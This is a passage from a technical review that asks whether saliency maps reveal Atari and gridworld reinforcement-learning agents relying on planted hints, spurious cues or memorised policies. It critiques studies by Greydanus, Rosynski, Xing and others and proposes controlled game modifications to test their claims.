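Greydanus and colleagues do not report how the overfit agents scored when the hints were removed or randomised. The design makes it very likely that these agents relied on the hints, but a fall in score would have shown this independently of the maps, along with how strong the reliance was. In some frames, the overfit agents' maps marked both the hint pixels and the ball, and it is not clear which an agent would have followed if the two had indicated different actions.

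The evidence from the maps is also visual. The paper shows example frames but does not measure, for instance, how much of the total saliency fell on the hint pixels.

### The student survey

Greydanus and colleagues then tested whether non-experts could use the maps. They showed 31 students videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy. The numbers of students below are calculated from the published percentages.

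| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11) | 58.1% (18) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

In their written answers, students generally said they had switched to the control agent after seeing that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

The students also said which piece of visual information they thought each agent primarily used. Without saliency maps, 67.7% said the overfit agent used the ball. With the maps, the same share said it used the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed the agent tracking the paddle, the ball and the bricks at once.

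Although 21 students identified the hint pixels, only 18 judged the control agent more robust, so at least three saw what the overfit agent was using and still did not judge it less robust.

The sample is small, and the net shift towards the control agent was seven students. If seven switched to it and nobody switched away, a shift at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure would be about 9%. The paper does not report individual answers, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to what happened.

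Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. If the multiple-choice options listed the hint pixels, that may also have drawn attention to them. Huber and colleagues raise the broader concern that such studies may measure how convincing a map looks rather than how well it reflects the agent's reasoning.

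### Agents that learned by imitation

The overfit agents learned to predict the expert's action rather than to maximise reward, and the hint gave them the answer directly. Imitation learning is prone to such shortcuts even when nobody plants them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes how an imitator can rely on features that merely accompany the expert's actions and still predict those actions well on held-out examples. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports an imitator in Pong that used the score digits to predict the expert's moves.

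A similar experiment puts the previous action on the screen instead of the correct next one. An expert often repeats the same action for several frames, so an imitator can predict the next action well by copying the one on the screen. *GABRIL* (2025) warns that such an agent may fail catastrophically when it plays on its own, because it keeps repeating the displayed action.

A reinforcement learning agent plays as it learns, so if it only repeats its last action, it loses points and training can correct the habit. An imitator that learns from recordings doesn't face those consequences. The hint experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often reinforcement learning produces cue reliance. Naturally occurring cues, as in Sonic and CoinRun, are a better guide to that. The experiment is stronger evidence about whether a saliency map can show cue reliance once an agent has it, because the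 map depends on the trained network, not on how the network learned.

### Cues that are harder to see

The hint pixels were close to an ideal target for this method. They sat together in a strip where nothing else in the game happened, and blurring them would smear the lit pixel into its neighbours and obscure which action it stood for. They were also refreshed in every frame, so these recurrent agents did not need to remember a hint. Blurring the latest frame would not have detected a hint held in memory, and Greydanus calls memory a major limitation of the technique.

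A cue spread over the whole screen would be much harder to find. The mask's weights add up to about 157 pixels, or 2.5% of the frame. If the logits respond in proportion to how much of the cue is left, blurring one patch removes at most about 2.5% of the cue's effect. The score squares the change, so the patch scores less than a thousandth of what a fully erased hint would. If the cue were the overall brightness of the background, blurring would not remove it, because it would average each pixel with neighbours of the same brightness.

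Duplicated cues cause a similar problem. If the same hint appeared in two corners and the network needed only one of them, blurring either corner alone would not change the output, so both corners would be blank on the saliency map.

Experiments on image classifiers support the concern about less visible cues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one age group. Unlike Greydanus and colleagues, they checked directly that the networks relied on the cue, by adding it to images from other groups. They counted a network as reliant only if its prediction switched to the cued group more than 85% of the time.

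They then compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity score on which identical images score 1. They did the same for networks that they had confirmed did not rely on the cue. For the hospital tag, the averages were:

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
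| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to mark it when the network did not. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both columns. All four methods performed poorly with the blurred background. These figures show why a control agent is needed, but they do not give the false-alarm rate of the perturbation method used on the Atari agents, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test.

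Their user study was also less encouraging than the student survey. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had a warning about possible cues, and 4 among people who saw no explanation. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier had both a warning and a different tool, which tests for concepts named in advance.

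The maps may still contain the information even if people miss it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations of this kind contain significant information about whether a model relies on a spurious cue, including one nobody knew about beforehand.

### When the cue belongs to the game

The hint pixels had no role in the game, so anyone who saw them highlighted could tell that something was wrong. Highlighting on the opponent's paddle in Pong is much harder to judge, because a good player has reason to watch the paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%.

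They noticed the shortcut in a different kind of agent, which turns the screen into a list of objects and chooses its action with a decision tree. The tree showed that the agent compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested ordinary convolutional agents on a version of Pong where the opponent still played but was invisible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though their saliency maps had looked sensible.

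Hiding the paddle also produces a screen that the agents never saw in training, which could harm even an agent that follows the ball. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the paddle visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops in this version too. The ball alone is enough to play well. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list, the resulting agent could play both standard Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

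Like gradient maps, perturbation saliency cannot distinguish here between an agent that is aiming past the opponent and one that is using the opponent to find the ball, because blurring the opponent's paddle will change the logits of both.

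## Seaquest agents that stay at one depth

In the hint experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew what the overfit agents relied on because they had planted it. Rosynski and colleagues looked for a memorised policy that had arisen in ordinary reinforcement learning. They drew gradient maps for agents trained on Seaquest and concluded that two had learned to stay at one depth and ignore the rest of the sea. Their claim that saliency maps can detect memorisation is based on these two agents.

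### The game and the agents

The player in Seaquest steers a submarine and fires torpedoes at sharks and enemy submarines, which cross the screen at several depths. (Rosynski and colleagues refer to "fish".) The player can also pick up as many as six divers. Colliding with anything except a diver destroys the submarine. A bar on the screen shows the oxygen supply, which falls at a constant rate until the submarine surfaces.

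According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, each kill is worth 20 points at first. Surfacing with six divers earns 50 points per diver and a bonus for any oxygen left, and it raises the value of later kills by 10 points, up to 90 per kill. A player who surfaces with fewer than six loses one diver. *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that surfacing with none means losing a life.

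An agent that never surfaces earns only the 20 points it gets for each kill. It starts with four submarines, so its score depends on how much it can shoot before four tanks of oxygen run out, unless it reaches 10,000 points and wins another submarine. Surfacing is hard to learn by trial and error because it helps only after the agent has collected divers, and the agent can lose a life by trying it too early. Random exploration also seldom takes the submarine far up or down, since six of the 18 actions move it up and six move it down.

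The first agent was a dueling network trained with double DQN, and it received four frames at a time. The second was an A3C agent, which received three. Neither had a recurrent unit.

Rosynski and colleagues also trained a recurrent agent that scored 9,521 points and surfaced when its oxygen ran low. An agent that never surfaced would need about 476 kills to match that score. They give no scores for the two agents that stayed at one depth. In their conclusion they say the agent earned a high reward, but earlier they describe the DQN agent in Seaquest as not well trained. They argue that the reward alone would have misled a developer, but readers cannot check this without the scores.

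### What the maps marked

| Agent | Output | Method | What the map marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Advantage stream | Guided backpropagation | A fish at the submarine's depth, with hardly anything on two others |
| DQN | Value stream | Guided backpropagation | Much the same, plus the oxygen bar |
| A3C | Critic | Plain gradient | Fish near the submarine's depth, and sometimes empty water beside it |
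| A3C | Critic | Guided backpropagation | Fish near the submarine's depth, and the submarine |
| A3C | Actor | Plain gradient and guided backpropagation | Nothing visible, because the gradients were too small |
| A3C | Actor | Grad-CAM | Fish and the submarine |

The DQN agent's value map showed a submarine that had run out of oxygen and needed to surface, which the agent had never learned to do.

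Rosynski and colleagues infer from the advantage map that the DQN agent had learned its behaviour "by heart" and paid no attention to anything outside a narrow band of water. They predict that the agent could hardly react if the fish suddenly swam diagonally, from the top right to the bottom left. Their more cautious conclusion is that the agent would probably cope less well with a change than a lower-scoring agent that swims towards the fish.

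The first inference is that the agent ignores the fish where the saliency map is faint. The second is that, because it ignores them, it will fail when they move differently.

### Whether the agent ignores the faint fish

A responsive agent may also give little weight to a distant fish. Fish in Seaquest normally cross the screen horizontally, and torpedoes fired left or right do too. A fish at another depth therefore cannot hit a submarine that stays where it is or be hit by its torpedoes, so a good player often has no reason to act on it at that moment. Xing and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated driving task. The agent drove smoothly and had learned to steer around other vehicles, and some of its saliency maps were strongest on vehicles that had come close to its car.

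Rosynski and colleagues could have run the same recording through the DQN agent and the recurrent agent that surfaced, then compared how strongly each agent's maps marked the fish at other depths. Their figures use matching screens to compare techniques, not agents. If the better agent's maps marked distant fish just as faintly, the faintness would not be a sign of memorisation.

Guided backpropagation can also omit a threat that the agent has detected. For example, a shark passing just above the submarine makes "up" a worse action but has no effect on "fire left". A guided map for "up" can leave the shark blank because the method blocks the negative signal, and a map for "fire left" leaves it blank because there is no signal to show. An agent that stays down because it has detected the shark could therefore produce the same maps as an agent that has not detected it.

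The A3C agent's plain gradient map partly answers this objection, because the plain gradient keeps negative signals and the critic's map was still almost blank outside the band. The DQN agent's plain gradient maps were too noisy to confirm the pattern. Rosynski and colleagues point out only the submarine and the oxygen bar in them.

### Why the critic's map is weak evidence

The A3C agent's critic predicts the reward that the agent's own policy will collect, and does not choose its actions. If the actor never leaves the band, fish elsewhere bring no points and do no damage, so an accurate critic should give them little weight. An actor whose actions depended on every fish on the screen, and which stayed in the band because other depths were dangerous, could have a critic with the same saliency map. The critic's map therefore adds little to the observation that the submarine stays at one depth.

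The actor's map would be more relevant, but its gradients were too small to see. Rosynski and colleagues show a scaled-up version for Breakout but not for Seaquest. A map of the difference between two logits, such as those for "up" and "fire left", would be better still, because it would show whether a fish above the submarine affects the choice between them.

The actor's Grad-CAM map was visible and marked the fish, but Rosynski and colleagues describe no difference in it between depths. They expected Grad-CAM to emphasise a particular fish when an agent was fleeing or targeting it, but found no such link in any of their agents.

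The DQN agent's advantage map is the most direct remaining evidence about the choice of action. It comes from guided backpropagation, so it is fully subject to the problem of hidden negative signals.

### What the maps add to watching the agent

Video of these agents shows that the submarine stays at one depth, but not why. The agent may not detect the other fish, or it may detect them and stay where it is anyway. A saliency map could in principle distinguish between these explanations, but for the reasons above, the published maps do not do so reliably.

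A submarine that fires left and right at one depth could be following a regular pattern that hits passing fish by luck. However, the saliency maps show strong gradients on fish at that depth, which suggests that the agent was reacting to them. This is evidence against the simplest form of memorisation.

A video of the submarine running out of air does not show whether the agent fails to register the oxygen bar or registers it but has no useful response. The bar is bright in the value map, which favours the second explanation because it suggests that the agent's estimate of future reward depends on the oxygen level. The plain gradient maps, as far as they can be read, also support this explanation, since the bar shows up more in the value stream than in the advantage stream. Rosynski and colleagues interpret the maps as showing that the agent connects the bar with the end of the episode but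 has not learned what to do about it. They also point out that an agent that keeps to its band will not learn to surface. A developer who accepted their interpretation would work on exploration or the reward before changing the convolutional layers.

### Whether the agents could have replayed a fixed sequence

The agents are very unlikely to have learned a fixed action sequence, despite the phrase "by heart", because this version of the game has built-in randomness. Rosynski and colleagues used Seaquest-v0 from Gym, OpenAI's library of environments, where sticky actions are on by default. *Tips Atari Env*, a user's notes on Gym from April 2019, already lists them for v0, so that setting predates the study. According to Gym's *Atari* documentation, v0 games also repeat each action the agent chooses for two, three or four frames at random, and the Farama Foundation lists the same setting for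 Seaquest-v0. Users can override the defaults, but Rosynski and colleagues do not mention doing so.

The random durations disrupt a memorised sequence in a different way from sticky actions. A sticky action delays one move, but the agent still sends the next one on schedule. A random duration shifts the timing of everything that follows. An action lasts three frames on average, with a variance of 2/3, so the total length of n actions has a standard deviation of √(2n/3) frames:

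| Actions taken | Average frames elapsed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 900 (15 seconds) | 14 frames |
| 1,200 | 3,600 (1 minute) | 28 frames |

After a minute, the sequence is typically almost half a second out of step with the game, enough to make many torpedoes miss. Sticky actions alone ruined the Brute's score in Seaquest.

The oxygen bar could partly solve this problem. It falls as game time passes, whatever the agent does, so a feedforward agent could use it as a clock and correct for the drift. However, the fish would also need to be in the same places every time, and they won't be once a delayed shot misses a fish it used to hit.

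A narrow habit fits these agents' behaviour best. If they play "by heart" at all, they are not repeating a fixed sequence of actions. However, it is hard to rule out a lookup policy, which stores a response to each familiar screen. Zhang and colleagues' maze agents kept their memorised solutions under sticky actions, and a lookup policy could also have strong gradients on nearby fish.

### Testing the prediction

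Rosynski and colleagues did not change how the fish move, so their prediction remains untested. Staying at one depth would not necessarily make the agent fail. A fish swimming diagonally would eventually enter the band, where the agent reacts. The agent might shoot it, or the fish might hit the submarine from above before the agent could turn and fire. The outcome would depend on the fish's speed and angle, and on whether the agent had learned to dodge.

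The study appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the Seaquest experiment since. Xing and colleagues cite it for nearly the opposite conclusion, that gradient-based saliency maps are generally poor. In their own test, an agent had to fetch a green object and leave two others alone. Guided backpropagation and four other gradient methods gave noisy maps that also marked irrelevant features, while perturbation maps marked only the agent and its target. This result shows how readable the maps are, but not whether they can reveal a memorised policy.

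Until recently, the right intervention was also awkward to carry out. *HackAtari* (2024), which describes the tool that Blüml and colleagues later used to modify Atari games, lists four changes for Seaquest: unlimited oxygen, gravity, no enemies, and enemies in random colours. None of them changes the path of the fish. Removing the enemies would at least show whether the submarine keeps firing into empty water, and unlimited oxygen would prevent the agent from using the oxygen bar to track time.

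Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, describe a newer tool that makes the test practical. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games, including Seaquest, as code that researchers can edit directly. A modification can move an object immediately after each step of the game. Three changes would test the argument:

| Change to the game | If the agent ignores other depths | If the agent responds to other depths |
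|---|---|---|
| Remove one fish at another depth and keep everything else the same | The action probabilities do not change | The action probabilities change in at least some situations |
| Let fish appear only at other depths | The agent stays where it is and scores almost nothing | The agent moves to where it can shoot them |
| Make fish swim diagonally into the band | The agent reacts only once a fish is in the band | The agent dodges or lines up a shot earlier |

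The first change tests whether the agent ignores the faint fish. With a DQN, researchers would compare the gaps between Q-values instead of action probabilities. They would also need to try many screens, because even a responsive agent need not react to every distant fish.

The second change is probably the fairest test of a narrow habit, because it removes the danger at the agent's depth while the fish still look and move as they did in training. A human player would go up or down to find them.

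The third change is the one Rosynski and colleagues had in mind, but its results would be harder to interpret because it puts fish at heights where the agent may never have seen them. That could lower a responsive agent's performance too. A version with fish crossing horizontally at those heights would show how much of any drop came from the unfamiliar screens.

All three tests need a control agent that moves between depths and scores about the same in the normal game. The agents that Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues trained on unmodified games mostly did worse on modified ones, so a lower score would not distinguish agents that stay at one depth from other agents.

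Researchers would have to train new agents in the rewritten Seaquest and look for some that settle at one depth, because small differences between the rewritten games and the originals prevent agents trained on the originals from transferring directly. This now takes fairly little compute, as PPO agents learning from pixels complete 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

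With enough agents, researchers could test whether saliency maps help diagnose memorised policies. For each agent, they would measure how much fainter the fish are in the maps outside its usual depth band, and use that difference to predict how far its score will fall when fish appear only at other depths. They could also predict the drop from the share of time the agent spends in that band, which requires no saliency map. The maps would be useful for diagnosis only if they improved on that second prediction.

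## How the maps differ between games, agents and techniques

The choice of technique can change the diagnosis. The evidence for a narrow habit in Seaquest came mainly from guided backpropagation, and a developer who had drawn only Grad-CAM maps might have missed it. Rosynski and colleagues compared six techniques across two games and four kinds of agent.

### Six techniques on Breakout and Seaquest

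Rosynski and colleagues trained two feedforward agents, a dueling DQN and an A3C agent, on both games. Their other two agents had an LSTM, a common type of recurrent unit, and played only Seaquest. One was another A3C agent, and the other was a dueling DQN with an attention mechanism, which learns to give some parts of the image more weight than others. The attention agent scored 9,521 points, and most of the published results come from it.

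Rosynski and colleagues called a technique stable if its highlights appeared in most frames of a video, and not stable if they appeared in at most one in every four or five.

| Technique | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Noisy | Noisy |
| Guided backpropagation | Stable; clear on the ball and the area above the wall, weak on the paddle | Stable; clear on most objects, including the oxygen bar and collected divers |
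| Grad-CAM | Showed the ball, its path and the paddle; missed the area above the wall | Showed the fish and submarine; missed the oxygen bar and collected divers; often inverted |
| G1Grad-CAM | Best of the six with the DQN; marked only the ball with A3C | Poor with the DQN, blank with the attention agent |
| Guided Grad-CAM and G2Grad-CAM | Unstable | Unstable |

The two product maps added nothing that guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM had not already shown.

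Guided backpropagation performed best overall, but it highlighted the paddle only faintly in Breakout. The DQN agent was feedforward and well trained, so it had to read the paddle's position from the screen to return the ball. The faint highlighting must therefore come from the technique, or from showing only the latest of the four input frames. Grad-CAM, which merges all four frames, showed the paddle more clearly.

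Grad-CAM did not mark the oxygen bar when the attention agent was low on oxygen. The agent surfaced at that moment and guided backpropagation marked the bar, so the agent very probably used it. Someone who relied on Grad-CAM could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored its air supply.

Rosynski and colleagues judged all this by eye and show one trained network for each of the six combinations of agent and game. That makes it hard to separate the effects of the game, the agent and the amount of learning. G1Grad-CAM worked well with the DQN in Breakout, where the agent was well trained, and badly in Seaquest, where it was badly trained. They also report that the contrast between positive and negative values in guided maps was stronger in better agents, but their best agent had a different architecture from the others.

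Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody knows the true mechanism inside a trained network, so a saliency map can look convincing and be wrong. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, which lets researchers test gradient methods on a complex system whose workings they know. The program's screens match the reference emulator's exactly in all 64 games they tried. However, a method that explains the console correctly could still mislead researchers about an agent.

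### Layers and outputs

Rosynski and colleagues compared convolutional layers only on the attention agent. Grad-CAM maps were less precise and more often inverted at later layers. G1Grad-CAM maps were blank at the first layer, but at the third they located the submarine better than Grad-CAM did. Whether a heatmap is blank can therefore depend on the layer as well as the agent.

The value and advantage streams differed much as Wang and colleagues had found in Enduro. In Breakout, the DQN agent's value map was stronger above the wall of bricks, where a ball that has broken through bounces between the bricks and the ceiling and scores repeatedly. Its advantage map was slightly stronger at the paddle. In Seaquest, the attention agent's value map was stronger on the collected divers at a moment when all six were aboard and surfacing would earn a bonus. The fish were also brighter in the value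 map than in the advantage map.

In Breakout, the A3C agent's actor gradients had to be scaled 250-fold to be visible, but Grad-CAM needed no such scaling. This is probably because software usually divides the finished Grad-CAM heatmap by its maximum, which hides how small the gradients used as weights are. Grad-CAM's actor map marked both the ball and the paddle, although it was inverted, and its critic map showed both objects clearly. G1Grad-CAM marked the ball strongly for both the actor and the critic but did not mark the paddle.

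### Maps from early in training

Rosynski and colleagues also saved the attention agent after 325 episodes (about 250,000 steps), when it had chosen 75% of its actions at random. They compared this network with the finished one, which had trained for over 5,300 episodes (about 13 million steps).

| Technique | After 325 episodes | After 5,300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | First marks around objects | Very noisy |
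| Guided backpropagation | Much the same as the plain gradient | Objects clearly marked, with negative values around them |
| Grad-CAM | Clearer than both gradient maps | Most important objects clearly marked |
| G1Grad-CAM | Clearest of the six; fish, submarine and remaining lives | Blank |

The agent's learning was not visible in the reward until about 1,500 episodes, which took two days. That is 4.6 times the 325 episodes needed with G1Grad-CAM, so Rosynski and colleagues say the method can reveal up to five times sooner whether a network is learning at all. In a two-week training run, such an early warning would save a lot of computing time.

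There is no map from the untrained network for comparison. Even random filters respond to edges and bright shapes, and in Seaquest most of these belong to fish and the submarine because the water is plain. A first-layer heatmap is a weighted sum of these responses, so it could highlight the right objects by accident. If the untrained network produced a similar map, the highlights at 325 episodes would not be evidence of learning.

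The factor of five also comes from a single training run and depends on when Rosynski and colleagues saved the network. The G1Grad-CAM map was blank for the finished agent, so a developer could not treat a blank map as a sign that learning had failed.

Even if the early highlights reflect learning, they show only that the network has begun to detect the objects. The agent could still learn either a responsive or a memorised policy.

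### Programming errors that the score hid

The maps were more convincing for finding programming errors, because Rosynski and colleagues could check the findings against the code. During development of the attention agent, one version scored over 3,000 to 3,500 points, about the same as a simpler network with attention, so the score gave no sign of a fault. They then used guided backpropagation on each stream and saw that only the advantage stream had learned. The value stream's gradients were strong but chaotic.

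This led Rosynski and colleagues to two mistakes in the value stream: a wrongly connected layer and an error where the two streams merged. The agent could probably still play because the advantage stream alone ranks the actions. The finished agent scored far higher, but they do not say how much of the gain came from the repair.

Rosynski and colleagues also used guided backpropagation to debug an A3C agent that would not learn. The agent had bidirectional recurrent layers, which process a sequence forwards and backwards, and the gradient from its output to the screen was zero. They drew maps starting from each layer in turn and traced the problem to the bidirectional layers. When they replaced these with LSTMs, the agent began to learn immediately. They also discovered from the maps that they had stacked the DQN agent's input frames wrongly.

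A zero gradient is strong evidence of a broken layer because training depends on the same kind of backward pass. If no signal gets back through a layer, the layers before it cannot learn from that output. A network that has memorised a policy works as designed and earns reward, so its gradients may look normal. The maps' success at finding broken layers is therefore little evidence that they can find memorisation.

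### No visible link to the chosen action

Grad-CAM and G1Grad-CAM produce a separate map for each action, but Rosynski and colleagues found no visible relationship between those maps and what their agents did. No object stood out as more important for the chosen action.

They suggest that averaging over feature maps made the differences too small to see. A more basic problem is that Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole screen. At the first layer, each cell covers only a small patch, so two fish that look alike and swim the same way produce nearly the same values in every feature map and get nearly the same brightness. The small differences that remain come from how each fish lines up with the filter's steps. Choosing a different action changes the weights, but that brightens or dims both fish together, so a first-layer map cannot show that the agent is fleeing from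 one and ignoring the other.

This also means that equally bright fish in a Grad-CAM map are not evidence that the Seaquest agents responded to every depth. Cells in later layers cover more of the screen and could distinguish the fish by their surroundings, but Rosynski and colleagues found the maps from those layers hardest to read.

This negative result matters more for diagnosing memorisation than how clearly the maps show objects. Responsive and memorised policies can both detect a fish, but they differ in how the fish changes the agent's actions. Rosynski and colleagues propose an action-specific form of guided backpropagation as future work.

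### Measuring the maps on Red-Fetch-Green

Xing and colleagues quantified a comparison of this kind using a task called Red-Fetch-Green. In a room of 8 by 8 squares, a red agent has to pick up a green object and leave a yellow and a blue one alone. They trained a PPO agent that succeeded every time.

In their example images, all five gradient methods looked noisier than Gaussian blurring. They then measured the maps on 10,000 states, counting saliency on the agent and the target as important and saliency on empty floor as unimportant. They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random important pixel is brighter than a random unimportant one. A random map would score about 0.5 and a perfect map would score 1.

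| Method | Important saliency | Unimportant saliency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.12 | 364.97 | 0.686 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.05 | 84.76 | 0.991 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.79 | 232.09 | 0.900 |
| Gaussian blur | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| SARFA | 58.40 | 42.17 | 0.895 |

SARFA is a perturbation method designed to pick out features that are specific and relevant to the chosen action.

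Gradient methods score better than their images would lead a reader to expect. Guided backpropagation put less than half as much saliency on the empty floor as blurring did, and its AUC was as good. SmoothGrad also did well, but Xing and colleagues had applied it to guided backpropagation. The complaint about noise is justified for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They computed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, which may have contributed to its poor result.

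The measurements leave out the yellow and blue objects and the walls, because their effect on the agent's decisions was uncertain. The table therefore would not show whether guided backpropagation wrongly marked the distractors. In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that perturbation maps, like gradient and SmoothGrad maps, put more than 60% of their relevance on the background.

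The test also assumes that the agent relies on what the task requires, which is reasonable for an agent that always succeeds in such a simple room. But if an agent had learned to rely on a cue in the floor, an accurate map would mark the floor and get a low score. A method's AUC on this test is therefore weak evidence of whether the method would expose a memorised policy.

On 128 by 128 colour images from CARLA, a driving simulator, blurring took 0.97 seconds per map on a graphics processor, compared with 0.0021 seconds for the plain gradient. The camera supplied a new image every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 images arrived in the time it took to produce one map by blurring. That is too slow for live monitoring, but less of a problem for recordings. At these speeds, maps for 10,000 images would take about 2.7 hours with blurring and 21 seconds with the plain gradient.

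### Retraining the agent to give cleaner maps

To get clean maps quickly, Xing and colleagues train a new network, the student, to imitate the original agent, the teacher. They call the method DIGR. It first computes blur maps for the teacher on a sample of states (1,000 for Red-Fetch-Green). It then trains the student to minimise two quantities together:

loss = (gradient saliency where the blur map is at or below 0.1) + α × (difference between the two policies)

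Each map has a maximum of 1, so the first term penalises the student's gradients on pixels where blurring barely changed the teacher's output. The second term keeps the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

On Red-Fetch-Green, the student's plain gradient maps had an important saliency of 72.52, an unimportant saliency of 0.00 and an AUC of 0.997. The student performed about as well as the teacher and was much more robust to four kinds of adversarial attack, which are small input changes designed to make the agent fail.

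However, the clean map describes the student. The teacher might rely on the overall brightness of the background, which blurring does not detect. Training would then penalise the student for using the background, and the student might learn to choose the same actions from other features. Its map would be clean and accurate, but the teacher would still depend on the background. The improved robustness also suggests that the two networks behave differently on unusual inputs, which is where a memorised policy would fail. DIGR is more useful for building an agent that is easier to inspect than for diagnosing an existing one.

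Other changes to training affect the maps too. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents on simulated control tasks with altered observations. It uses AUC to measure how well the regions they attend to match the task-relevant pixels. Two existing training methods scored 0.833 and 0.862, and the paper's own method scored 0.908.

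### Shapley values

More recent work uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features of the agent's input. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply the method to an agent's actions, the reward it goes on to collect and its predictions of that reward. For actions, the calculation starts from the average probability of action a when only a set C of features is known:

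v(C) = E[ π(a|S) | S agrees with the current state on C ]

The average is over states the agent visits. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is revealed, across all possible orders of revealing the features.

Averaging a hint's credit over every order in which the hints can be revealed handles the duplicated hints that make blurring fail. Suppose either of two identical hints is enough to raise the probability of an action from 0 to 1. The first one revealed gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives ½.

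The same calculation can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is almost always level with the ball, so its position roughly predicts where the ball is, and therefore what an agent that looks only at the ball will do. The paddle would receive nearly half the credit whether the agent used only the ball or only the paddle, so Shapley values of this kind could not show which one the agent relies on.

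Calculating Shapley values exactly is also impractical for images, because the number of feature sets doubles with every feature and a stack of four Atari frames has 28,224 pixel values. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains a network to predict the values instead. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features, the network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. The largest version tested had 36 features, too many to check the predictions against exact values.

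For Atari, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a convolutional network to reduce each stack of frames to 16 numbers, then estimates how much each number contributed to the agent's action. The reduction makes the computation manageable, but a learned number does not correspond to a place on the screen, so the result cannot show whether the agent used a fish, a timer or the score.

Simpler models were also trained to imitate each agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, a decision tree almost exactly matched the returns of the PPO and DQN agents it copied. In Road Runner, it earned 102.7% and 98.9% of their returns. The simpler models learned from screens from the agents' ordinary play, so this agreement does not show how the agents would act if the game changed.

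The A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man had a clearly memorised policy. It took the same action throughout, and the contributions of all 16 features were close to zero, as they should be for an agent that ignores its input. A map scaled to its own maximum could have hidden this by making tiny values look bright. Counting the agent's actions would have been enough to reveal the problem.

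## Pong agents and the fixed winning shot

Greydanus and colleagues also drew blur maps for a Pong agent whose strategy they had not planted. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes an A3C agent with an LSTM that had trained for 40 million frames and won over 95% of its games. It often won points with a "kill shot" that the game's built-in opponent could not return. To someone watching without saliency maps, the agent seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then send the ball to the top.

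While the ball was approaching and the agent was moving into position, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the agent hit the shot, they highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues reason that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent hardly needs to watch them. They conclude that the agent had learned to win a point through "a precise series of actions" and had overfitted to this particular opponent.

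The paddle is bright in the saliency map because blurring it changed the agent's output. This suggests that the agent was checking where its paddle was and correcting the position. It does not fit well with the conclusion that the agent was replaying a fixed action sequence, since blurring the paddle would not then have changed the output.

An agent might need to check its paddle more than the ball because the paddle's next position is harder for it to predict. A3C agents normally draw each action at random from the actor's probabilities, and this network received only the screen, not the action it had just taken. Sticky actions would make the paddle even less predictable, but the paper does not say which version of the Gym environment the agent played.

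### The ball may have been in memory

Between bounces, the ball in Pong travels in a straight line, so its positions in two frames are enough to work out its path. By the time the ball nears the agent's paddle, the LSTM has processed many frames that show it. The blur affects only the latest frame, so earlier frames and whatever the LSTM has stored from them are unchanged.

Suppose the agent's estimate of the ball's height is 90% a prediction from memory and 10% a reading from the current frame. Blurring the current frame would then remove at most a tenth of the information. The saliency score squares the change in the logits, so the ball would score about a hundredth of what it would if the blur removed it from every frame, and it would be almost invisible on the saliency map even though the agent depended on it completely.

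Greydanus and colleagues give a similar explanation for the ball's faint saliency, which is that its movement is predictable. But a player can predict the ball without having memorised a shot. For example, a person who sees the ball leave the far paddle can glance away and still return it.

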